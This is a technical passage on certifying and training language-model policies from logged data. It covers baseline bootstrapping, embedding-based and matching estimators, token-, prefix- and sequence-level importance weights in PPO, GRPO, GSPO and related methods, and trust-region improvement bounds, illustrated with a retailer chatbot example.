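*Baseline bootstrapping* restricts the candidate policy instead of improving the estimate. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action occurs in each situation in the logs. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It can shift the remaining probability to the well-observed action that looks best.

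The theorem promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}.$$

|X| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, V_max limits the size of the return, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so for a fixed V_max the first term grows linearly with the horizon rather than exponentially. Laroche and colleagues also report better results than competing methods, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, on a 5 × 5 gridworld and on randomly generated problems. In their experiments, the original test by Thomas and colleagues did best with δ = 0.9, which is far too loose for a useful certificate.

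The guarantee needs much more data than the experiments used. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, examined it on a simulated boat that tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over, a problem with 25 positions and five actions. The best-performing threshold in their experiments was seven visits for each action in each position. To guarantee a loss of at most 8, against a baseline that scored 29.5, they calculated a threshold of 1,832,114 visits. That figure uses δ = 0.95 in their formula, and at the intended 0.05 it is about 2.07 million. With thresholds this high, the algorithm returns the baseline on any realistic dataset.

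Related methods did better but still needed a lot of data. Scholl and colleagues found that the safety proof for a popular softer version was invalid, and they corrected the method. With a million logged steps, the corrected version averaged 35.4 in its worst 1% of runs, well above the baseline, but it guaranteed only 21.5. Another method guaranteed 37.6 from the same amount of data, using an approximate variance and assuming normality. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it too returned little more than a less random version of the baseline.

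For text, the main problem is that the counts are too low. Even if the old model chose between only two equally likely words at each position, a million replies to the *same* message would contain each possible 20-word opening about once. Almost every longer opening in the logs occurs only once, so the algorithm copies the old model nearly everywhere and could change at most the first few words of replies to very common messages.

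The formula is even less favourable because its 2^|X| term makes the threshold grow in proportion to the number of situations, and text has an astronomical number of them. A version designed for text could remove this term, because appending a token has a known result, but it would still need repeated prefixes.

Laroche and colleagues also trained a neural-network version that replaces exact counts with *pseudo-counts*, which count similar situations in the data toward a new one. This could work for text, but their theorem covers only problems with a finite number of situations and exact counts. A guarantee based on pseudo-counts would need an assumption about how similarity between situations relates to reward.

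### Weighting groups of similar responses

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, make such an assumption explicit. They note that ordinary importance weighting and doubly robust estimation are already the best possible in the worst case, up to constant factors, unless the problem has additional structure. Their method, MIPS, attaches an *embedding* e to each action, which can be a category or a list of numbers describing it. It then weights by embeddings instead of actions:

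$$w(x,e) = \frac{p(e \mid x, \pi_c)}{p(e \mid x, \pi_b)}.$$

The refund-and-voucher example already does this. It sorts millions of possible replies into two categories and gives every refund the weight 0.625, whatever its wording. The retailer can estimate these weights by having both models write replies and counting how many fall into each category, without collecting any new rewards.

MIPS requires that the logging policy sometimes produce every embedding that the candidate produces, and that the action have *no direct effect* on the reward once the prompt and embedding are known. For the retailer, the second condition would require all refund offers made in reply to the same message to be equally successful on average.

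If both conditions hold, the gain is large. With 10,000 logged replies of any length, the truncated bound from the original test would typically be about 0.675 for the new model at δ = 0.05. That is enough to certify the model against a known baseline value of 0.64.

If wording does matter, the certificate can be wrong. Suppose half of the old model's refund offers are friendly and settle 75% of complaints, while the other half are curt and settle 45%. The average is 60%, as before. The tuned model writes only curt refund offers, so its true success rate is 62.5%, below the old model's 64%. MIPS still estimates 70%. This bias of 7.5 percentage points doesn't shrink with more data, so with a large sample the test will almost certainly certify the worse model.

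Saito and Joachims give a formula for this bias. For each pair of actions with the same embedding, it multiplies the difference between their rewards by the difference between their importance weights, then by the logging policy's probability of each action given the embedding. A more detailed embedding reduces the bias because fewer actions share it, but it also makes the weights more extreme. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) points out that with a sufficiently fine embedding, MIPS behaves almost like ordinary importance weighting. An embedding that identifies every response exactly would bring back the full product of token ratios.

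In simulations with 10,000 samples, ordinary weighting had 1.4 times the mean squared error of MIPS when there were ten actions and 12.4 times when there were 5,000. Saito and Joachims also tested MIPS on 100,000 recommendations from an online shop with 240 fashion items. MIPS was more accurate than ordinary weighting in about 80% of runs when an automatic procedure chose which parts of the embedding to use. Without that procedure, the two methods performed about the same.

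The procedure drops parts of the embedding because a small bias can be worth accepting for a large reduction in variance. In one simulation with 20 embedding dimensions, hiding four of them gave the lowest error. This trade-off is sensible for a point estimate but risky for a certificate, because a lower confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for bias.

Good embeddings are also hard to design by hand. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from the intermediate outputs of a reward model trained on the logs, and reports more accurate estimates than with predefined embeddings. But training a reward model on the old model's replies does little to make its embeddings distinguish kinds of replies that aren't in the logs.

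### Matching new responses to old ones

OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, needs no token probabilities. It uses old responses with human labels, a similar or larger number of unlabelled responses from the new model, and an automatic judge that scores both.

The method represents each response, together with its prompt, as a point in an embedding space. It then looks for non-negative weights on the old responses, adding up to 1, that make them resemble the new ones as closely as possible. The measure of resemblance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total distance over which one would have to move the old points' weight to match the new points. The estimate is

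$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{g}(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g^*(z_i)-\hat{g}(z_i)\big),$$

where ĝ is the judge's score, g* is the human label, z_i are the old responses and z̃_j the new ones.

Since the method is free to choose the weights, the best match assigns each new response's share to the nearest old one. Apart from some smoothing that makes the computation easier, OTROPE takes the judge's score for each new response and adds the judge's error on the nearest labelled response. The weights can't explode because none can exceed 1.

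Xiang and colleagues tested this on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The reward was 1 if a response beat an opponent's and 0 if it lost. The Arena labels came from Koala, an early chatbot with 13 billion parameters. The judge combined five small language models. The table gives average errors over ten repetitions with 1,400 to 1,600 labels.

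| New policy | True win rate | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Arena | 0.755 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Arena | 0.607 | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, RewardBench 2 | 0.870 | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row. It also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, used alone as a judge. The importance weights in this comparison came from a classifier because the models' token probabilities were unavailable, so the table doesn't compare OTROPE with exact weights.

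Most of these errors are still larger than the 0.03 difference the retailer wants to detect. The results also depend on the embedding. Halving its dimension from 128 to 64 raised the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.010 to 0.076. Simply adding the judge's average error on old responses, without any matching, had an error of 0.080, nearly the same.

The theorems show that the estimate converges to the true value, but they don't supply a lower confidence bound. They assume that the old responses cover the parts of the embedding space where the new ones lie, and that the judge's error changes gradually across that space. The guaranteed convergence is also very slow. One term in the error bound falls as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is the effective dimension of the embeddings, which Xiang and colleagues estimate at 24 to 29. With d = 24, a thousand times as many labels would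 reduce that term by only about a quarter. Actual errors may fall faster, but a certificate can use only the guaranteed rate.

### Checking similarity from the logs

The retailer can use its logs to show that a similarity assumption is false. If curt and friendly refund offers have the same embedding but different success rates in the logs, "refund" is too coarse a category. The retailer can also measure how quickly the judge's error changes between neighbouring labelled replies.

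Saito and Joachims acknowledge that the no-direct-effect assumption is hard to verify from logged data alone. Logs can't show that it is true for replies they don't contain. If the old model never wrote a curt refund offer, its logs can't show how customers respond to one. An embedding may also place "your refund has been issued" close to "your refund has not been issued", although their rewards are likely to be very different.

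Xiang and colleagues say that even the coverage condition can't be formally verified from a finite sample, but they offer a useful check. For each new response, they divide the distance to the nearest old response by the distance to the nearest other new response. This ratio was about 0.98 on Arena but nearly 6 on RewardBench 2, where it exceeded 2 for 94% of the new responses, so the old labels there were a poor match for the new responses.

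Even when the ratio is near 1, the neighbours may not be close. For GPT-4 on Arena, the average distance was 0.855 to the nearest old response and 0.871 to the nearest new response. If the judge's average error can change by at most L per unit of distance, the matching step could be wrong by up to 0.855L. To keep this below 0.01, L would have to be at most about 0.012, which means the judge's error would be almost the same everywhere. We can't establish from the logs that this holds for the new responses.

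### Reward assumptions that would support a certificate

The two-world limit disappears only if an assumption rules out the bad world, or makes the logged rewards informative about S. Several assumptions about reward would be strong enough:

- **The reward depends only on a summary of the response that both models produce reasonably often.** The summary could be the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question or the refund amount entered in a database. The original test is then valid with weights for the summary, provided those weights are accurate.
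- **The reward changes by at most a known amount between similar responses.** A test can estimate the new responses' rewards from their nearest labelled neighbours, then subtract the largest change that the assumption allows as well as a margin for sampling error. The limit must come from outside knowledge, because the steepest change seen in the logs may not be the steepest there is.
- **The reward follows a known formula with a few unknown coefficients.** For example, it might be a weighted sum of accuracy, politeness and length. The logs then need enough variety in these features to estimate the coefficients, but they don't need to contain the candidate's typical responses. A learned reward model is a much more flexible version of this assumption.

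Jiang and Li warn that every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible. If a certificate relies on such an assumption, its δ accounts only for sampling error, and only if the assumption is true. Someone therefore has to justify the assumption separately, ideally before seeing the test data.

The logged rewards must also measure the effect of the response itself. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) notes that standard off-policy evaluation assumes they do. Suppose customers can choose between two models, and those with simple complaints tend to choose the older one. If the logs don't record how difficult each complaint was, the older model's replies will look better than they are, even if all the assumptions above hold.

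## Reweighting by token, by prefix and by whole sequence

Language-model training also uses importance weights. A training program usually splits a large batch of responses into smaller batches and updates the model after each one, so most of the responses come from a slightly older version of the model. In *asynchronous* training, some machines keep generating responses while others update the model, so the responses can be many updates old.

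Researchers have tried several weights that vary far less than the full product of token ratios, and some make training more stable. But they don't help certify a model that writes long replies and is rewarded at the end of each one, because the weighted average reward no longer estimates the new model's expected reward.

### One reply under six weightings

The most common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, weight each token by its own ratio u_t. They multiply it by an *advantage* A, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO estimates the advantage with a second network. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so every token in a response has the same advantage. A token then contributes

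$$\min\big(u_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the training objective, where "clip" moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. If A is positive, raising the token's probability stops paying off once u_t reaches 1 + ε.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces CTPO, which multiplies the ratios from the start of the response up to token t. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSPO, which uses the geometric mean of the token ratios over the whole response. GSPO helped train Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

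The table compares these weights for a 1,000-token reply in the 55/45 example that contains the tuned model's favoured word 575 times. The reply's log weight is about 10. The table assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the reply, and gives the variance of each weight over the old model's replies.

| Weight | Formula | Value for this reply | What the mean weighted reward estimates | Bias for the new model's value | Variance |
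|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token (PPO, GRPO) | u_t | 0.9 or 1.1 | The old model, with only token t chosen by the new one | Either direction | 0.01 |
| Prefix (CTPO) | w_t = u₁…u_t | About 150 halfway through | The new model up to token t, then the old one | Either direction, none at t = T | 144 halfway through |
| Full product | w = u₁…u_T | 22,000 | The new model | None | 21,000 |
| Length-normalised (GSPO) | w^(1/T) | 1.01 | Neither model | Either direction | 0.00001 |
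| Truncated | min(w, 8) | 8 | At most the new model's value | Downward | 1.2 |
| Clipped on both sides | clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) | 1.2 | Neither model | Either direction | 0.008 |

The two-word reply "Refund sent" illustrates the first three rows. It has probability 0.30 under the old model and 0.72 under the new one. Suppose only this reply earns a reward. Weighting by the first word's ratio, 1.5, gives 0.45, the success rate if the new model chose the first word and the old model the second. Weighting by the second word's ratio, 1.6, gives 0.48, the success rate with the roles reversed. Only weighting by the product of the two ratios gives 0.72, the new model's success rate.

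### Why the length-normalised weight estimates neither model

A valid weight averages 1 under the old model, but the length-normalised weight averages less than 1 whenever the two models differ, because taking a root is a concave operation:

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[w^{1/T}\big] < \big(\mathbb{E}_b[w]\big)^{1/T} = 1.$$

In the 55/45 example with 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.995, which is a small error. But the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.003, so they barely distinguish one reply from another. If the old model settles 70% of complaints, the weighted mean must lie between 0.695 and 0.698, even though the tuned model's success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 99%, depending on which replies succeed.

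Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects the average, but the result still estimates the performance of a policy other than the tuned model. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) shows that a weight raised to a power between 0 and 1 is, up to a constant, the exact weight for a "bridge" policy between the old model and the tuned one. With a power of 1/1,000, the bridge policy in the 55/45 example chooses the favoured word 50.005% of the time, compared with 50% for the old model and 55% for the tuned one. A certificate based on these weights would therefore apply to a policy that is nearly identical to the old model.

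The TETPO algorithm uses the data to choose the largest power that keeps the effective sample size above a target. It outperformed other methods at training on stale mathematics responses. Choosing the power this way is a sensible compromise for an update, but it changes the policy being evaluated from one group of responses to the next.

### Rewards that arrive along the way

Prefix weights have an older use in off-policy evaluation. Zhang and colleagues trace it to work by Precup and others in 2000 on *per-decision* importance sampling. Suppose a reward r_t depends only on the prompt and the first t tokens. The ratios after token t average 1 given everything before them, so they can be left out:

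$$\mathbb{E}_b[w\,r_t] = \mathbb{E}_b\big[w_t\,r_t\;\mathbb{E}_b[u_{t+1}\cdots u_T \mid y_1,\dots,y_t]\big] = \mathbb{E}_b[w_t\,r_t].$$

For example, the retailer might give half a point if the first 100 tokens contain an apology and half a point if the reply settles the complaint. In the 55/45 example, the prefix weight for the apology has a second moment of 2.7, compared with 21,000 for the full weight of a 1,000-token reply. The retailer could easily tell from the logs whether the new model apologises more often. But the other half point still needs the full weight, so the estimate of the total is almost as noisy as before. If the whole reward arrives at the end, w_T = w and per-decision weighting changes nothing.

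Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise its expected reward. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, so even when the reward comes at the end, each term can have its own weight. They prove that the prefix weight makes each term unbiased and varies less than the full weight. If every position contributes the same variance c, the full weight's variance is larger by a factor of

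$$\frac{(1+c)^T-1}{(1+c)^t-1}.$$

For token 100 of 1,000 in the 55/45 example, that is a factor of about 12,000.

The proof requires an advantage that depends only on the text up to token t. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use the reward of the finished response for every token, as GRPO does. This practical version is biased because the old model wrote the rest of that response, so the update credits each token with how well the *old* model finishes from there.

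CTPO still outperformed GSPO and GRPO when Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems using Python code, in up to five turns and 8,000 tokens. On four sets of competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8% with CTPO, 55.5% with GSPO and 54.6% with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4%, 47.7% and 43.2%, respectively.

Most of CTPO's gain over GSPO on the larger model seems to come from widening the clipping range in proportion to √t. With a fixed range, the larger model averaged 55.7%, almost the same as with GSPO. The spread of the log prefix weight grows roughly as √t, so the fixed range clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones.

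### Two training objectives

Token ratios leave out how changing one token affects everything around it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, an analysis from October 2026, shows that token-level and sequence-level weights give unbiased gradients of different objectives. The objective for full-sequence weights is the true expected reward, while the one for token ratios is a *surrogate* that starts from the old model's value and adds the effect of changing each position on its own.

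For "Refund sent", changing the first word alone adds 0.15 to the old success rate of 0.30, and changing the second alone adds 0.18. The surrogate is therefore 0.63, compared with a true value of 0.72. The missing 0.09 comes from changing both words together.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) derives the same approximation by expanding the product of ratios:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}u_t \;\approx\; 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-1).$$

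This is accurate when the ratios are close enough to 1 that their combined changes are small. But for the reply with 575 favoured words, the right-hand side is 16 and the full weight is about 22,000. The surrogate can also fall outside the possible range of rewards. If the successful replies are the 70% in which the old model used the favoured word most, the surrogate puts the tuned model's success rate at about 1.8. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds this kind of error, but for a given average divergence per token, the bound grows with the square of the length.

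The surrogate can be good enough for training because, near the old model, improving it also improves the true objective. But the old model here is the policy in the program that generates responses, which can differ from the policy in the training program. Suppose the generating policy has a success rate of 0.70 and the training policy has 0.72. An update to 0.71 improves on the generating policy but makes the trained model worse. The October analysis gives this as one way token-level training can fail, and recommends reducing the mismatch between the programs. Token ratios correct only for differences at the token itself. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* finds that differences in the preceding and following text bias the update to the same order as differences at the token do.

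*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection to token ratios when every token shares one final reward. Suppose two responses have the same opening but only one reaches the right answer, and the new model is more likely than the old one to continue correctly. The opening is now more valuable. Its token ratios can't reflect this because they are identical in both responses, but the full weights can. The surrogate values an opening by how well the old model would finish it, so the objection is consistent with the October analysis, which shows that a shared final reward still gives the right gradient for the surrogate.

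### Matching the weight to the unit of reward

Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Since the reward is given to the whole response, they weight and clip the whole response. They also argue that a token ratio cannot correct a difference in distributions because it comes from a single draw at each position. In their view, it only adds noise, which accumulates over long responses.

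The first argument supports using the full product, but GSPO takes its T-th root, which removes nearly all of the correction. *VESPO* (2026) also notes that length normalisation makes the estimator biased and that hard clipping is still necessary. The second argument would also rule out the full weight, since that too comes from a single response. Importance sampling averages over many draws, and they don't all have to come after the same text.

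Zheng and colleagues took the root because, without it, a few tokens could change the weight dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In its experiments, the raw sequence ratio was practically unusable, but models trained well with the length-normalised ratio.

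To test GSPO, Zheng and colleagues split each batch into four parts and updated a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after each. They clipped the normalised weight at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. The example reply's normalised weight of 1.01 is far above the GSPO limit. For a 1,000-token response, the GSPO limits correspond to full weights of about 0.74 and 1.49. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but reached higher scores on mathematics and programming with the same amount of computation.

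It also helped with a problem specific to *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. After a single update, about 10% of the subnetworks that processed a given response had changed, which made individual token ratios jump. GRPO needed an extra procedure to reuse the earlier choice of subnetworks, while GSPO trained normally without it.

GSPO's stability probably comes from giving nearly equal weights to the responses it keeps and ignoring those whose probability has changed too much. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses the limiting case, in which every ratio is set to 1. This removes the variance from large ratios but gives the update a bias that grows as the new model moves away from the old one.

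### Long and short responses

Mao and colleagues agree that the weight should cover the whole response but object that GSPO treats responses of different lengths unequally. In about 217,000 training responses, the standard deviation of the log weight was roughly 0.03√L for a response of L tokens. GSPO divides the log weight by L, so the standard deviation becomes roughly 0.03/√L, which falls as responses get longer. With limits of ±0.0004, about 67% of 1,000-token responses would fall outside the range, compared with 18% of 10,000-token responses.

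A fixed range for the full weight has the opposite effect. With the upper limit of 1.667 that Mao and colleagues used for one baseline, and a matching lower limit, the shares would be 59% and 86%. In both cases, length helps determine which responses the model learns from. If long wrong answers are clipped more often, for example, training does less to discourage rambling. In the experiments with a fixed range for the full weight, responses eventually grew very long and contained a lot of filler.

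Their alternative, FSPO, keeps the full weight and clips its logarithm at ±0.03√L for a sequence of L tokens, so the clipping rate is roughly the same at all lengths. At 10,000 tokens this allows weights up to about 20. Using 20 as a fixed upper limit did not help, which suggests that scaling the range with length matters more than widening it. On three mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a best average of 49.8% with FSPO, 47.8% with a fixed range for the full weight, 47.7% with GRPO and 47.0% with GSPO. On a smaller model, the fixed range had a slightly higher best average than FSPO. The reported configuration lists one random seed, so differences of a point or two may be partly luck.

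FSPO's weights are also unsuitable for a certificate. Mao and colleagues treat the average log weight as zero, which works for choosing a clipping range. But their formula gives the log weight a standard deviation of 3 at 10,000 tokens. If the log weight is normal, it must then average −4.5 for the weight itself to average 1. If the log weight averaged zero, the mean weight would be about 90.

### Adjusting updates by effective sample size

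Clipping changes the weights, but another option is to change how far the model moves. As described earlier, Huang and colleagues found that the effective sample size collapsed shortly before asynchronous training did. They respond by shrinking the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{effective share of the batch}}{\text{effective share with fresh responses}}}.$$

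VCPO shrinks each update to a third of its normal size if the effective share falls from 90% to 10%. It also truncates full-sequence weights at 8 and subtracts a reward baseline chosen to minimise the variance of the update. It computes the effective sample size before truncating the weights, so a collapse is still detectable despite the cap.

Huang and colleagues compared this with synchronous training, which waits for fresh responses before each update. They used lags of up to ten updates for the first two tasks and two for the last, in which the model could call tools and write up to 12,000 tokens.

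| Task | Before training | Synchronous | VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 1.6% | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 40.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 5.3% | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The last VCPO run had 220 updates instead of 300, so some of its time saving comes from stopping earlier. In a separate test, training remained stable with responses 128 updates old. On school mathematics with a lag of 12 updates, truncation and masking eventually failed, and GSPO did not reliably prevent collapse. GSPO's success in its own experiments may therefore depend on fairly fresh data. Huang and colleagues did not test VCPO on mixture-of-experts models.

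*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) also uses effective sample size, but calculates it from individual token ratios. When the effective sample size falls, the method lowers the cap on the ratios and strengthens a penalty for moving away from the old model. In one experiment, the generating program stored numbers at lower precision than the training program. By the 30th iteration, the model trained with GRPO scored below its starting point on all five benchmarks, while the model trained with the paper's method remained above its starting point.

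Fakoor and colleagues point out that response length alone doesn't reduce this version of effective sample size, because it never multiplies the ratios together. In the 55/45 example, it is 99% at every length. With full-sequence weights, the effective sample size at 1,000 tokens approaches about one in 21,000 as the number of replies grows. An engineer who sees "99%" on a training chart should therefore check which version it shows before using the logs to evaluate a model.

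### A good direction and a valid bound

An update only has to point in roughly the right direction, and the next batch can correct some of its errors. Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the more evenly clipping affects responses of different lengths, the closer the clipped update must be to the direction of the true one. Halving every weight would leave the update's direction unchanged but would halve an estimate of the model's success rate.

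A certificate needs weights whose errors can only lower the estimate. When rewards are non-negative, truncating weights from above meets this requirement, which is why the original test does it. *Masking*, which sets every weight outside a chosen range to zero, also meets it. Clipping from below can inflate the estimate because it raises small weights. For 4,000-token replies in the 55/45 example, clipping to between 0.8 and 1.2 raises almost every weight to 0.8. If the old model settles 70% of complaints, the clipped estimate for the tuned model is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, even if the tuned model almost always fails.

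PPO's formula avoids this error. It takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so when the reward is non-negative it truncates only from above. Applied to the full sequence weight with ε = 0.2, it would support a valid lower bound, but at 1,000 tokens the truncated weights average only about 0.12, and no amount of data could certify a success rate above that. Raising the cap from 1.2 to 8 increases the limit to only about 0.28. In practice, PPO and GRPO apply the formula to single-token ratios, which gives a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate objective but no bound on the new model's value.

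*Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) notes that researchers in off-policy evaluation have long tended to avoid the product of ratios, often by using ratios between states, which for text are themselves products of ratios. The training researchers measured their final results without any of these weights. Zhang and colleagues and Mao and colleagues had the trained models write up to 32 new answers to each test problem and counted how many were correct.

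## Improvement guarantees that rely on small policy changes

The surrogate that PPO and GRPO optimise is much easier to estimate than the new model's value. If we could also prove a limit on its error, a large enough surrogate gain would certify an improvement. Such proofs base this limit on how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Researchers call the set of policies close enough for such a proof a *trust region*. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (October 2026) still presents the classical proof as a formal guarantee of steady improvement.

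For replies of thousands of tokens, the proven error exceeds the whole range of rewards unless the two policies are almost identical.

### The surrogate gain

With u_t as the token ratio at position t and R as the reward, the surrogate estimates the new model's gain over the old one as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_b\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-1)\Big].$$

Each ratio averages 1 given the text before it, so if each has variance c, the sum over T tokens has variance Tc. In the 55/45 example with 1,000 tokens, the sum's variance is 10, compared with about 21,000 for the full importance weight. With the sum, a standard error of 0.01 would require at most 100,000 logged replies instead of 210 million, and this requirement grows only in proportion to reply length.

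If we can prove that L differs from the true gain by at most B, then L > B implies that the new model is better. A real test would also have to replace L with a lower confidence bound, because L is an estimate.

### Where the two factors of T come from

Let g_t(s) be the change in expected reward if the candidate chooses token t after the text s and the old model writes the rest. The true gain adds up g_t over texts that the candidate writes, while L adds it up over texts that the old model writes:

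$$J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_b)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_c}[g_t(s)], \qquad L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_b}[g_t(s)].$$

In the "Refund sent" example, letting the candidate choose the second word after "Refund" adds 0.3 to the success rate. The surrogate weights this gain by 60%, the old model's chance of beginning with "Refund", but the candidate begins with "Refund" 90% of the time. The surrogate therefore leaves out 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09 of the improvement.

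*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the classical bound for rewards between 0 and 1 as follows.

1. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities after any text. Then g_t is never larger than 2ε in size.
2. If we match the two models' random choices as closely as possible, they pick different tokens with probability at most ε at each position. Their texts have therefore diverged before position t with probability at most (t − 1)ε.
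3. Replacing the old model's texts with the candidate's can change the average of g_t by at most 2 × 2ε × (t − 1)ε.
4. Adding this up over all T positions gives 2T(T − 1)ε².
5. Let κ be the largest KL divergence from the old model's next-token probabilities to the candidate's after any text. Pinsker's inequality says that ε² ≤ κ/2, so

$$|\text{error}| \le T(T-1)\,\kappa.$$

One factor of T comes from the number of positions where an error can arise, and the other comes from the number of earlier tokens that could already have changed the text.

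A κ of 10^−4 corresponds to a small change, such as moving a choice between two words from 50/50 to about 50.7/49.3. With this κ, the bound is 0.038 for a problem with 20 decisions, like the advertising task. At 4,096 tokens it is 1,677, even though the reward can't exceed 1.

### Tighter bounds

Li and colleagues improve on the second step. KL divergence adds up over tokens, but total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the total variation between the models' distributions over the text before position t is at most √((t − 1)κ/2). The resulting bound grows as T^1.5. Another version uses the distance between the models' whole responses at every position, which leaves only one factor of T.

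The table gives their results assuming 4,096 tokens, κ = 10^−4, ε = 0.005, a total KL divergence K of 0.01 nats per response, and a total variation distance D of 0.05 between whole responses.

| Bound | Formula | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)κ | 1,677 |
| Square-root shift | (4/3)T^1.5 κ | 35.0 |
| Whole-response KL | 2T√(κK) | 8.2 |
| Whole-response total variation | 4TεD | 4.1 |

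Li and colleagues call their guarantee the first non-vacuous one for long responses. The last bound, 4.1, is about 409 times smaller than the classical one, but it is more than four times the reward range. The guarantee would therefore apply only if the surrogate predicted a gain larger than the reward range allows.

For the T^1.5 bound to fall to 0.01, κ would have to be

$$\frac{3 \times 0.01}{4 \times 4096^{1.5}} \approx 3\times10^{-8}.$$

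In the two-word choice, that means moving from 50% to about 50.012%. The classical bound would need a κ of about 6 × 10^−10.

### The largest change in any context

Both ε and κ are maxima over every text the models could reach, including texts that no sample contains. The proof requires maxima because the candidate may reach some texts more often than the old model does, and a low average over the old model's replies is weak evidence about g_t on those texts.

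Li and colleagues show that the average divergence between two models can be tiny even when the maximum is large. Suppose the models agree everywhere except after one unusual opening, where the KL divergence between their next-token distributions is 1 nat. If the old model writes that opening once in a million replies, the total KL divergence is only 0.000001 nats, but the maximum, κ, is 1. Li and colleagues conclude that controlling the average is provably insufficient. That is true for their bounds, but the example doesn't rule out other bounds that use only averages.

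The training method *Trust Region Masking* compares the old and new models' full next-token distributions at every position of each sampled response. If the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any position, the method leaves the whole response out of the update. Removing only that token would keep the later tokens in the update, even though they continue text that the new model might not have written.

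Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking does not establish the condition the proof needs. The bound applies only if the divergence is below the threshold everywhere, in which case the mask removes nothing. Otherwise, the masked and full surrogates can differ greatly even when the rejection rate is tiny. Li and colleagues therefore recommend the acceptance rate as a diagnostic and suggest keeping it above 70%.

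However, even one rejection disproves the condition, so a 70% acceptance rate can only be a guide to training stability. Even if the method accepted all of 10,000 independent responses, the maximum could still be large, because we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in 10,000 of the old model's responses violate the threshold.

An appendix offers a guarantee without this condition:

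$$J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_b) \ge L_A - B_A - r - D.$$

Here L_A is the surrogate gain from accepted responses, B_A bounds the error in L_A, and r is the rejection rate. This inequality can never certify an improvement, because L_A − B_A is at most the true gain from accepted responses, which can't exceed D. Subtracting D therefore leaves zero or less, even before subtracting r.

### What masking did in training

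Li and colleagues tested masking by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. With PPO's clipping, the mismatch between the generating and training programs grew and scores on competition problems declined. Training stayed stable when they rejected responses whose largest per-token KL exceeded 0.05, or whose average exceeded 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest KL and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together.

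This is evidence that masking can stabilise training, but it does not certify anything about the resulting model. The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the κ in the numerical example. For 4,096 tokens, even the T^1.5 bound would be about 2,600 with each distance capped at its maximum of 1.

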